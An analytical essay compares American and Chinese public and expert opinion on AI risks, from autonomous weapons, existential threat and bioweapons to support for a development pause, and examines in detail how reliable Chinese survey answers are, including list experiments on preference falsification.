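Americans and Chinese could share a fear of weapons that kill without human supervision, or of terrorists with a home-made virus, since both countries would be safer if nobody had either. Fear of the other country's army is different, because it may lead each public to want its own army to build more military AI. Suppose 60% of Americans fear Chinese military AI and 60% of people in China fear American military AI. Rivals who fear each other do sometimes agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear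 missiles, but the matching percentages wouldn't show that either public wanted limits.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, commissioned Ipsos to poll people about them. In December 2018, 60% of Chinese respondents and 52% of Americans opposed these weapons, according to Amnesty International USA. When Ipsos repeated the poll two years later, an average of 61% of respondents across 28 countries were opposed, the same share as in 2018, according to its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Opponents outnumbered supporters in China, the United States, and every other country surveyed except India, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*.

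The 8-point gap in 2018 is weak evidence that people in China were more opposed. Ipsos surveyed between 500 and 1,000 people in each country, so the gap has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points. If weighting doubles that margin, the gap falls within it. It is safer to conclude that about half or more of the respondents in each country opposed these weapons.

The question may also have encouraged opposition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* reports that the question opened with a statement that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of such weapons, which hints that something is wrong with them. People can also oppose a weapon on moral grounds without fearing it.

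A more recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), avoids that introduction. It studied support for military AI in nine countries, including China. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each country between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), then answered other questions on 7-point scales. The table gives some of the average answers.

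| Item | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI identifies targets for air strikes (appropriate) | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention (appropriate) | 4.31 | 4.98 |
| Machines should never decide on life and death without human control (agree) | 6.05 | 5.49 |
| Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable (agree) | 5.15 | 4.98 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions (agree) | 5.27 | 4.20 |
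| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity (agree) | 5.59 | 4.89 |
| The other country behaves responsibly in the world (trust) | 2.90 | 3.22 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in both countries. Americans rated it 0.70 points below the average of the other five, and Chinese respondents rated it 0.48 points below. These differences are more informative than the raw scores because a tendency to give high marks raises the ratings of all six uses. They suggest that people in both countries object to removing the human, and that Americans object somewhat more strongly.

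Chinese respondents mostly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions on their own, yet on average they rated a system that does so as fairly appropriate. This may be because the survey described the system as defensive. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that moral objections would matter more for an offensive system.

The true difference in attitudes to the autonomous system may be larger than the table shows. About 22% of Americans did not rate it, compared with 10% of Chinese respondents. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the six uses tended to have stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons and to see fewer benefits in AI. If the Americans who did not rate the system shared these views, their ratings would have lowered the American average.

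However, the averages are only approximate. In Jungherr and colleagues' tests of measurement equivalence, the six military questions only narrowly met the stronger standard for comparing averages, and only when lethal and non-lethal uses were treated separately.

In the 2018 poll, Chinese respondents were more opposed to autonomous weapons than Americans were, but they are now more accepting of them than Americans are. Opinion may have changed, but the question was also different. The mention of the United Nations could have had more effect in China, where respondents in the 2026 survey had more confidence in international rules and institutions than Americans did (5.66 compared with 5.09). This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require asking the old question again.

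Much of the greater Chinese support for military AI seems to come from liking AI in general. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits is associated with 0.45 points more support for its military uses. Chinese respondents scored 0.69 points higher on benefits, which would account for about 0.31 points of the 0.51-point gap in overall support. This association doesn't establish that liking AI causes the support, but lower concern about military AI in Chinese survey responses may partly reflect greater optimism about AI in general.

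### A question about threats to humanity

The same survey also asked general samples in both countries about existential threats, which neither the survey of Beijing students nor the Munich index did. On average, Americans agreed more strongly than Chinese respondents that unchecked AI development could pose such threats, by 0.70 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 before adjusting for weighting. The gap was larger, at 1.07 points, on the item about losing control over our lives, but respondents could as easily have been thinking of an algorithm that rejects a loan application as of a machine nobody can shut down.

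These results are evidence that people in China fear catastrophe less than Americans do, but the Chinese average of 4.89 is still on the "agree" side of the midpoint of 4. In both countries, people agreed more with the statement about existential threats than with any of the other three about AI's risks, including the one on unemployment.

The word "unchecked" also helps to test whether people in China are calm because they trust their government to keep AI under control. The statement describes AI that nobody is controlling, so if trust in the government were the whole explanation, the gap between the two countries should mostly disappear. It doesn't, though some respondents may have ignored the condition or found it hard to imagine.

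Translation could have affected the answers in either direction. The questionnaire was translated from German into English, and then from English into Chinese. The Chinese version refers to AI development that is "not under control", which sounds worse than "unchecked", but also to a threat to human "survival", which is more literal than "existential threats". Jungherr and colleagues report no test of measurement equivalence for this question.

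Some Chinese answers may reflect a general attitude to AI more than a view on the specific question. Chinese respondents agreed more than Americans did that AI helps political parties communicate with voters (5.04 compared with 4.25), although China has no competitive national elections.

### The other country's military AI

Neither public trusts the other country much. Both averages in the bottom row of the table are on the distrustful side of the midpoint, and Americans are slightly more distrustful. Americans rated their own country 4.64 for behaving responsibly, and Chinese respondents rated theirs 6.17. None of these questions is about AI, so they measure distrust of a rival and don't show how much people fear its drones.

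The Munich Security Conference's results from November 2025 have the same limitation. Chinese respondents ranked the United States as the top risk, with a score of 38, while Americans were more worried about political polarisation and an economic crisis than about China. But Americans gave every risk except the European Union a score of at least 44, so they still scored China higher than Chinese respondents scored the United States. Which public fears the other country more therefore depends on whether ranks or scores are compared.

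Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, by 0.10 points for each extra point of perceived risk. They had expected the opposite. The pattern was fairly consistent across the nine countries surveyed. Some of these people may think that if AI is dangerous and an enemy will have it, their own side needs it too. Others may regard AI as powerful, for good and ill. The survey data are consistent with both explanations.

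Trust in China had no clear association with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. This counts against the first explanation, at least for American attitudes to China. If Americans wanted military AI because they feared China, those who trusted China less should have been more supportive. In several European countries, however, people who distrusted Russia tended to be more supportive.

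The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American security practitioners and experts between April and July 2026, and 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Many of the respondents were current or former officials, and 47% had experience in the defence department. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's dangers, supported the survey. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the result doesn't establish that most such experts expect AI to raise the risk. It also doesn't show whose AI they were worried about, since American systems could start a crisis too.

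The closest Chinese counterpart is a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which used a survey and interviews with "dozens of senior experts" to rank ten external risks to China in 2026. Tension over Taiwan came first. According to the report, it could escalate if American forces deployed "intelligent unmanned weapons systems" nearby, among other ways. So at least some experts in each country see military AI as a possible source of conflict with the other. But we can't tell from these surveys which group is more worried, because the American one asked specifically about AI and the Chinese one covered external risks of every kind.

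### Terrorists with AI

No published poll seems to have asked people in both the United States and China whether they fear terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This is the only one of the three fears with no two-country data, which is a serious gap because the ability to help an amateur make a bioweapon is one of the proposed halt triggers.

The Munich index comes closest to covering fear of AI weapons and misuse. It includes the use of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons "by an aggressor", but doesn't mention AI. In November 2024, the main fears in China included the United States and an aggressor's use of biological or nuclear weapons. The Munich Security Conference notes that none of China's top risks were among the top risks in any other country. On its own, this would suggest that a treaty aimed at bioweapons might appeal to the Chinese public more than to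 most others.

A year later that looked less likely. The top three Chinese fears in November 2025 were the United States, trade wars and a future pandemic. Each weapons item scored at least 44 in the United States and at most 28 in China, so Americans appear more afraid of all three kinds of weapon. But Chinese scores were low for nearly everything, so the gap is weak evidence about bioweapons in particular.

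"Aggressor" also suggests an enemy state more than a terrorist group. Chinese respondents ranked the United States as a leading danger in both years, so some may have been thinking of American weapons, and their answers would then reflect fear of a rival.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American experts, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security. A third thought AI already made it meaningfully easier to develop bioweapons, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI worsens the danger of biological research being used to cause harm, compared with 41% for chemical research.

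They disagreed about whether the main threat came from small groups or from governments, which have the resources to turn a pathogen into a weapon. They also disagreed about whether the hard part is designing a pathogen or producing and spreading it. Someone who thinks production is the obstacle has less reason to want a halt when a model learns to design viruses, however much they fear bioweapons.

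The Tsinghua experts' list of ten risks doesn't include bioweapons. AI-enabled cyberattacks came eighth, and the report warns that AI allows even people with little skill to launch sophisticated attacks. It names foreign states and telephone fraud gangs among the possible attackers. Terrorism came ninth, but that entry is about attacks by groups such as the Pakistani Taliban on Chinese citizens and projects abroad, and doesn't mention AI. The experts may still fear AI-assisted bioweapons. The list covers only external risks expected in 2026, so it could easily have left out a danger that many of the American experts placed two or three years away.

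## Whether Chinese survey answers can be taken at face value

A sceptic could argue that Chinese survey answers are too unreliable to support either reading of the gap. People in China may hide their fears, pollsters may reach people who don't represent the public, and a question's meaning may change in translation. If these errors are large enough, we can't tell from the polls whether the Chinese public fears AI less than the American public or just as much.

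In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys*, Carter, Carter and Schick advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinions in China. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) Whether their advice extends to questions about AI depends on how many people hide their political views and whether admitting to fear of AI is as risky.

### Counting opinions that people won't state

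Preference falsification means hiding one's real view. For example, an engineer in Shenzhen who privately thinks AI could kill everyone might tell a pollster that she isn't worried, because her employer builds AI and the state promotes it.

A list experiment estimates how many people do this without identifying any of them. In a hypothetical example, a pollster splits 1,000 respondents at random into two groups of 500.

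1. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I prefer tea to coffee". Each person reports how many of them they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.40.
2. The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "AI could one day wipe out humanity". The average is 1.75.
3. Chance alone decided who went into which group, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.35 therefore comes from the fourth statement, which means that about 35% agree with it.
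4. The pollster also asks people directly, and 20% agree. The difference of 15 points is the estimate of how many hide their view.

Someone who answers "two" has not revealed whether they agree with the statement about AI. But anyone who agrees with all four statements reveals their view by answering "four". Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them.

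The drawback is imprecision. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.85, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85² / 500 + 0.85² / 500) ≈ 0.105

or about 10.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for the direct question. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 12,000 respondents.

### What list experiments have found in China

Carter and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 internet users in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. Around 95% supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with between 65% and 70% in the list experiment. Support for China's system of government was between 85% and 89% when asked directly and just over 50% in the list experiment. Averaged across their questions, people overstated their support for the government by 28.5 points. That is about twice the 14-point average in a review of 21 studies of authoritarian countries, and well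 above the 7 points that other researchers found in Russia.

Even these estimates may be too low. Carter and colleagues noticed that support was highest for the statement that named Xi, which was the riskiest to reject, and they suspect that some respondents feared online surveillance even in the list experiment. A simpler explanation is that some people like Xi more than they like the system.

Other studies found smaller gaps, depending on the question. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 internet users in 2018, soon after China abolished the term limit on its presidency. The table gives their results, and those on Xi, as the share of people with an unwelcome opinion who hid it. For example, when asked directly, 10% did not say that they trusted the central government. The list experiment estimated that 23% did not trust it, so more than half of that 23% hid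 their view.

| Opinion | Stated openly | List estimate | Share who hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't trust local government | 28% | 33% | 16% |
| Doesn't support ending the term limit | 40% | 63% | 36% |
| Doesn't trust the central government | 10% | 23% | 59% |
| Doesn't support Xi | 5% | 30–35% | about 85% |

These shares are rough. Nicholson and Huang's list estimate of trust in the central government ranges from 56% to 97%. That range includes the 90% who said they trusted it, so the gap between the estimate and what people said may be due to chance. The political scientist Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points on a similar question in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13. Carter and colleagues object that some of his harmless statements, such as one about attending a sports match every week, were easy to check, and that people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count on their fingers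 in front of the interviewer. Two other online studies found gaps of 25 and 28 points.

### Whether fear of AI is that sensitive

No published study seems to have used a list experiment to measure fear of AI in China. But it is possible to work out how much hiding it would take to explain the gap on extinction. In the survey of Beijing students, 17.3% saw AI as a threat to the human race, compared with 44% of Americans who thought it likely to end it. If the true share among the students were also 44%, the share of fearful students who hid their view would be

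(44 − 17.3) / 44 ≈ 61%

This assumes that nobody pretended to be afraid. By the table's estimates, admitting a fear of AI would have to feel about as risky as admitting distrust of the central government.

Political caution seems unlikely to have made the students understate their fear of AI catastrophe, because the government itself warns about AI, and Xi Jinping has raised the concern that it might escape human control. Corvino and Li thought that only two of their nine questions had political implications, the ones on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States. The students' answers also suggest that they weren't especially guarded. They chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, which is arguably a more politically sensitive concern in China than extinction. Dai (2014) found, in a list experiment in Beijing, that self-censorship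 depended on the issue.

However, the students had reasons to be careful. They gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and a WeChat account can usually be traced to a real person. Corvino and Li describe the answers as anonymous but say that fear of repercussions was hard to control for. Chinese censors have also removed some posts that make AI look dangerous.

People may also hide their views even when they don't fear punishment. Nicholson and Huang asked respondents how much they adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. Those who do so more overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that people express trust partly out of politeness. Students might similarly overstate their enthusiasm for AI at a university where many hope to work in technology.

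My best estimate would be a guess, but the table at least gives a range.

If 16% of the fearful students hid their view, the same rate as for distrust of local government, the true share of fearful students would be 21%. If 36% hid it, the same rate as for the term limit, the share would be 27%. Both shares are well below 44%.

Some of the 19% of students who were neutral or uncertain may also be fearful. Nicholson and Huang's list experiment suggested that about 56% of people who gave a neutral answer about the term limit didn't support the change. If the same proportion of the neutral students privately saw AI as a threat, the total share who see it that way would rise to 28%.

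The Munich Security Conference urges caution with its Chinese results. Its index is more exposed to self-censorship than the student survey because respondents rate how well prepared the country is for each risk, which comes close to grading the government. A person can name any of the top three Chinese fears, such as trade wars, without criticising Beijing. These answers could come from people who are holding back or from people who sincerely worry about those things.

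### Who the online panels miss

Online panels exclude people who don't go online and rarely include internet users who wouldn't sign up for surveys. In China, the people left out are disproportionately older, rural and poorer. Ipsos says that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and that readers should take it to represent the more "connected" part of the country.

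Quotas only partly correct the skew in online samples. Nicholson and Huang set quotas to match China's internet users, but their sample was still younger and more educated than that population, which they call typical of online surveys in China. Even a panel with the right number of 70-year-olds will tend to include those most comfortable with technology.

The people missing from the panels are therefore probably less enthusiastic about AI than those on them. It is harder to say whether they fear extinction more. In the United States, older people and those who never use AI tools were less concerned about AI ending humanity. If the same is true in China, a better sample would show less optimism and less fear of extinction.

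Sampling can also make the candour problem worse. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government, while those with low incomes didn't. So a panel with too many affluent people would also have too many people who give the approved answer.

### Rules on surveys for foreign clients

Foreign organisations that commission surveys in China must use a licensed firm, and a "social survey" also needs official approval, under the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (*涉外调查管理办法*, 2004). The rules cover any survey that a foreign client pays for, helps to run or receives the results of. They define market surveys as those about goods and commercial services, and social surveys as all others that gather information on society. They also ban surveys that could endanger national unity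 or violate the basic principles of the constitution.

When officials introduced the rules, they said the aim was to protect state secrets and social stability, according to *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004) by the CECC, a US government commission on China. The rules were still in use in the 2020s. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's approval procedure, *行政许可事项实施规范*, cites them alongside regulations from 2021.

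These rules probably affect which questions pollsters ask more than how people answer them. Ipsos's question on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks could pass as market research. A question on whether the authorities could stop a dangerous AI system looks more like a social survey, and a firm might leave it out to protect its licence. This could help explain why benefit questions are much more common than threat questions in Chinese polls, although there is no public record of officials rejecting a question about AI.

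The rules don't prevent all political polling. The Carter Center's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* reports a survey that the American non-profit ran with Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. It asked 2,506 people in China for their opinions of neighbouring countries and Taiwan, which is a more sensitive subject than chatbots.

### Agreeing with everything and avoiding extremes

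Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out, perhaps from politeness or to finish sooner. If this habit is more common in China, it would inflate the share of Chinese respondents who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

The student survey limits how much automatic agreement can explain. A student who agreed with everything would have agreed both that AI will do more good than harm and that it could threaten humanity. Only 17.3% agreed with the second statement, so at most 17.3% can have been agreeing automatically. Excluding that many students would lower agreement with the first statement only from 80% to 76%. Automatic agreement would also raise the share who saw AI as a threat, so without it that share would be even lower.

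Reluctance to choose the ends of a scale could lower the Chinese share in results such as GlobeScan's, but people in China don't avoid extremes on every subject. On all three of Carter and colleagues' direct questions about support for the government, the most common answer was the strongest one. Political pressure may explain those answers, but they show that respondents will use the end of a scale when they have a reason to.

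### Words without a settled Chinese meaning

The switch from "transformative AI" to "frontier AI" in the student survey may have made little difference, because neither term appears in the English text of the questions that Corvino and Li print.

"Loss of control" is harder to translate well, because Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything short of their standard of control counts as a loss of it. By a strict standard, a driverless taxi that stops in the middle of a junction is out of control. A respondent with that in mind may call loss of control likely without expecting a catastrophe.

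Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that the Chinese term for "existential risk", *shengcun fengxian*, appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research, which are infrequent. Many respondents will therefore be meeting it for the first time. Gittings also gives an example of a translation that exaggerates Chinese alarm. In the English version of a 2023 government document, the survival of civilisation is an "existential issue", but the Chinese adjective means something closer to "actual" or "realistic".

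Translating a question back into English can catch a wrong word, but it doesn't show whether people have come across the idea before. Pollsters could describe the event instead of using an academic term, for instance by asking how likely it is that AI will one day kill everyone on Earth. That question is easy to translate, and people can answer it without knowing the term.

### American polls under the same scrutiny

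Wording also has large effects in American polls, which don't involve translation or an authoritarian government. Results on extinction ranged from 4% to 46%, and results on regulation also varied widely. Corvino and Li cite a November 2022 poll in which 82% of Americans supported regulating AI, and a January 2023 poll in which 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate it as the government regulates drugs. That 27-point difference is as large as the gap between the Beijing students and Americans on the threat to humanity.

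The share of fearful students who would have had to hide their view for the two groups to be equally fearful also depends on which American question is used. Rethink Priorities found that 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. If that is the right comparison, the share is 21%, instead of 61% using the 44% figure. The 44% figure is probably the better match, but the uncertainty about the American figure matters at least as much as the uncertainty about how candidly the Chinese students answered.

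### Polls that leave China out

Several of the polls that ask most directly about AI's dangers didn't include China. The Elders' *Existential threats*, from a group of former world leaders, reports an August 2024 survey of 10,659 people in the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, in which 60% saw AI as a significant threat. In June 2026 Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and Vietnam but not China. According to GZERO Media (2026), the most common concerns included losing control of advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

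The published evidence on China comes more from questions about AI's benefits than from questions about fear, so it is easy to mistake a lack of data on fear for a lack of fear. The shortage of data can also lead people to rely on unreliable figures. The Elders' summary states that 79% of Chinese respondents think AI development should pause, but this figure comes from separate desk research, and the summary doesn't name the survey. The figure is more than twice the share of Beijing students who wanted a pause.

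### Which errors could reverse the result

The optimism gap is large enough to survive quite severe errors. Take Ipsos's 2026 figures on benefits, 85% in China and 38% in the United States. Suppose people in China overstate their optimism about AI by 28.5 points, as much as they overstated their support for the government. The Chinese figure would fall to 56.5%. Now suppose that the panel also fails to represent 30% of Chinese adults, and that only a fifth of those people see more benefits. The national figure would be

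0.7 × 56.5% + 0.3 × 20% ≈ 46%

which is still 8 points above the American one. Even if none of the missing people saw more benefits, it would be just under 40%. So hidden opinions and poor sampling could shrink the gap a great deal, but they could reverse it only if both were worse than this or another large error pointed the same way. Habits of agreeing seem too weak to do it, and "benefits" and "drawbacks" are ordinary words that translate easily.

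The gap in fear of catastrophe is less certain. If the students understated their fear by 28.5 points, the true share would be 46%, slightly above the American 44%. If they understated it by 13.7 points, the size of the gap on trust in the central government, the true share would be 31%, still below the American share.

The same doubt applies to the nine-country survey on military AI, where the gap on existential threats was 0.70 points on a 7-point scale. If 17.5% of Chinese respondents privately agreed at 6 but answered 2, that would be enough to produce the whole gap. That share is high for a question the government hasn't made taboo, but it is within the range that list experiments on politics have found. A slightly harsher or softer translation could also explain part of the gap.

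Researchers could test this directly by running the same list experiment on extinction in both countries. With 1,000 people in each, the difference between the two estimates would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the experiment could detect a gap of 27 points but not one of 5.

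## Whether worry becomes support for stopping

Survey questions about the threat from AI don't measure whether people would accept a halt that meant giving up the money, medicine or military advantage more powerful AI might bring. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may still oppose a halt because they expect the other country to cheat. Support for a halt may also come from people who dismiss talk of extinction but want to protect their jobs.

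Many people seem to worry about AI catastrophe without supporting a pause, or to support a pause without that worry. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw the risk without supporting a pause. Among the Beijing students, only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race but 35% supported a pause, so at least half of those who supported one hadn't agreed that AI was such a threat.

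In Rethink Priorities' 2023 data, Americans who worried more about AI, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely, were somewhat more likely to support a pause. Those who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. The optimism gap between the two countries may therefore matter more to support for a halt than to measures of fear. If the same pattern holds in China, a public that expects great benefits from AI will be reluctant to stop it, even if it is also afraid.

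### A six-month pause

Pollsters in both countries asked about the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter. Besides the student survey, Corvino and Li report Chinese results from the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by Professor Zeng Yi.

| Survey | What would pause | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US adults, 2023 | Certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
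| Rethink Priorities, US adults, 2023 | Certain kinds of AI development | 51% | 25% |
| Corvino and Li, Beijing students, 2024 | Large-scale AI systems, worldwide | 35% | 43% |
| Center for Long-term AI, Chinese sample | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% | – |
| Center for Long-term AI, Chinese sample | All research on large AI models | 5.65% | – |

The two American polls differ partly in wording. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" had signed it and that others disagreed, and suggests that this more neutral wording lowered support. This may not fully explain the difference, because YouGov still found 60% in favour with another version that also included an opposing argument.

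Among people who took a side, 45% of the students supported a pause, compared with 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. The students' youth may explain some of the gap, since the oldest Americans were the most supportive. Their gender ratio explains very little of it. Roughly 30% of American men opposed a pause, compared with 20% of women, so an American sample that was 60% male, like the students, would have about 26% opposed instead of 25%. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group of Americans that Rethink Priorities examined.

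The date may matter more, since only the Americans answered while the letter was in the news.

In the Center for Long-term AI's survey, support fell sharply when a pause covered more. If the two figures were alternative answers to a single question, about 33% of the sample wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. When the letter appeared, the leading models were American, so a pause on models above the level of GPT-4 would have given Chinese companies time to catch up. Most Chinese respondents didn't support it, even though national rivalry was a reason to.

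Rivalry is also a poor explanation for the students' answers, because they were asked about a worldwide pause. A student who feared only that China would stop while the United States continued had no reason to object, unless she doubted that other countries would comply or thought a pause would keep China behind the United States. Many of the 43% who were opposed presumably just wanted AI development to continue.

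Both Chinese results date from 2024 or earlier, so opinion may have changed since.

### What Americans want in 2026

American polls on stopping AI are more recent, but their results vary with the options offered. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for American AI companies, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Elbalad News' Arabic article on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reports that 47% chose to slow down for the same purpose, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to go faster.

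The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" programs that surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% of those polled supported it, as did 63% of Republicans.

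The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. The think tank asked the same people about similar bans in several ways.

| Poll, 2026 | Proposal | For | Against, or chose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | 66% |
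| Politico | Pause more advanced models | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% | 8% |

The temporary ban would have lasted until research proved the more powerful systems safe, which is close to the proposal that 82% agreed with. At least 61% of voters must have agreed with that proposal without choosing the ban over safety standards. Their answers may be consistent, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. But respondents could also agree that companies should be able to control what they build without giving anything up, whereas choosing the ban meant rejecting an attractive alternative.

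Support for slowing AI seems to have grown little while fear of it has risen. In a 2023 poll that the AI Policy Institute commissioned from YouGov, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The comparable Quinnipiac figures three years later are 77% for slowing or stopping AI and 5% for speeding it up. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in September 2023 thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, not far below the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill. Concern about human survival rose much more, from 46% to 73%, though partly because the wording changed.

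Worry can rise a lot without producing many new supporters of a slowdown, partly because so many people already supported one. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast. Some of them may want nothing more drastic than safety tests.

### Regulating without stopping

Regulation is popular in both countries. Among the Beijing students, 85% thought the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed. In the Center for Long-term AI's sample, 90.8% supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. In the United States, Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% opposed this.

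But many of these people don't want a halt. Among the students, 85% wanted regulation and 43% opposed a pause, so at least 28% held both views. In the Center's sample, no more than about 33% wanted either kind of pause, so at least 58% wanted mandatory rules but no pause. The students grew up with an example of regulation without a pause. Corvino and Li point out that China began regulating AI in 2021 and has also given its top laboratories the resources to compete with Western ones.

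Support for regulation isn't a good measure of fear in China either. Americans who expect AI to do more good than harm tend to be less keen on regulating it, whereas the students were very optimistic and wanted regulation anyway. They may have been thinking of privacy, their greatest worry about AI, or endorsing what their government already does.

Voters preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21% when the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose, which is again the most relevant comparison for a halt trigger. The standards would require safeguards that stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. Either capability could also serve as a halt trigger. If a model could help make a bioweapon, the standards would let its company add a safeguard and carry on, but a halt agreement would require every company in both countries to stop training more powerful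 systems.

The pollsters didn't ask what should happen if the safeguards failed, which is when a halt trigger would apply. Voters may have assumed the safeguards would work. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told Time after an earlier poll that people don't see stopping AI as an option, dislike giving companies free rein, and overwhelmingly want development with guardrails.

Regulation can also have nearly the same effect as a halt. Drug regulators can block the sale of a medicine that fails its trials, and an agency with the same power over AI could keep a dangerous model off the market indefinitely. But a company could still train the model and use it internally, which a halt agreement would forbid.

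### Racing and cooperating

The students seemed to think that safe AI development depends on cooperation between China and the United States. Asked whether AI would be developed safely without it, 60.7% disagreed and 25.7% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have expected AI to be dangerous even with cooperation. Corvino and Li add that the answer matches the preferences of the students' government, which may have made it easy to give.

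Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about winning the AI race. In June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The share calling it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and rose with age from 26% of people under 30 to 56% of those aged 65 and over. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race.

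An American can want her country to lead and also believe that AI won't be safe unless China cooperates, so the 60.7% and the 43% don't show that the students want to cooperate and Americans want to race. In polls by the AI Policy Institute in late 2023, 59% of Americans supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% opposed it, but 71% also disapproved of Nvidia selling advanced chips to China.

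Americans also tend to choose safety over leading in AI when pollsters ask them to pick one. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% considered it important to compete with China, but 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, according to Elbalad News. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters in Change Research's April survey preferred stricter rules even if that meant ceding the lead to China. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters had supported keeping that lead and slowing China down.

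Other polls are less clear. Politico's respondents were split on slowing down if it meant falling behind, and CBS News found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. The results may differ partly because Change Research asked about accepting rules, while Politico asked about accepting a slowdown.

Giving up a lead is a sacrifice only for people who think their country has one. In Pew's survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level and 33% weren't sure. When Change Research asked voters about ceding their country's lead, many may have felt they were giving up very little, so their answers could overstate what Americans would sacrifice for safety.

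### A pause if the other country pauses

No American poll seems to have asked whether people would support a halt if China halted too, although that question comes closest to describing a halt agreement. Suppose that 40% of Americans want a halt whatever China does, 25% want one only if China halts too, and 35% oppose any halt. A poll that doesn't mention China could then find anything from 40% to 65% in favour, depending on how many of the 25% assume that China would halt too. So a majority might support a joint halt even though Politico's poll found 48% in favour.

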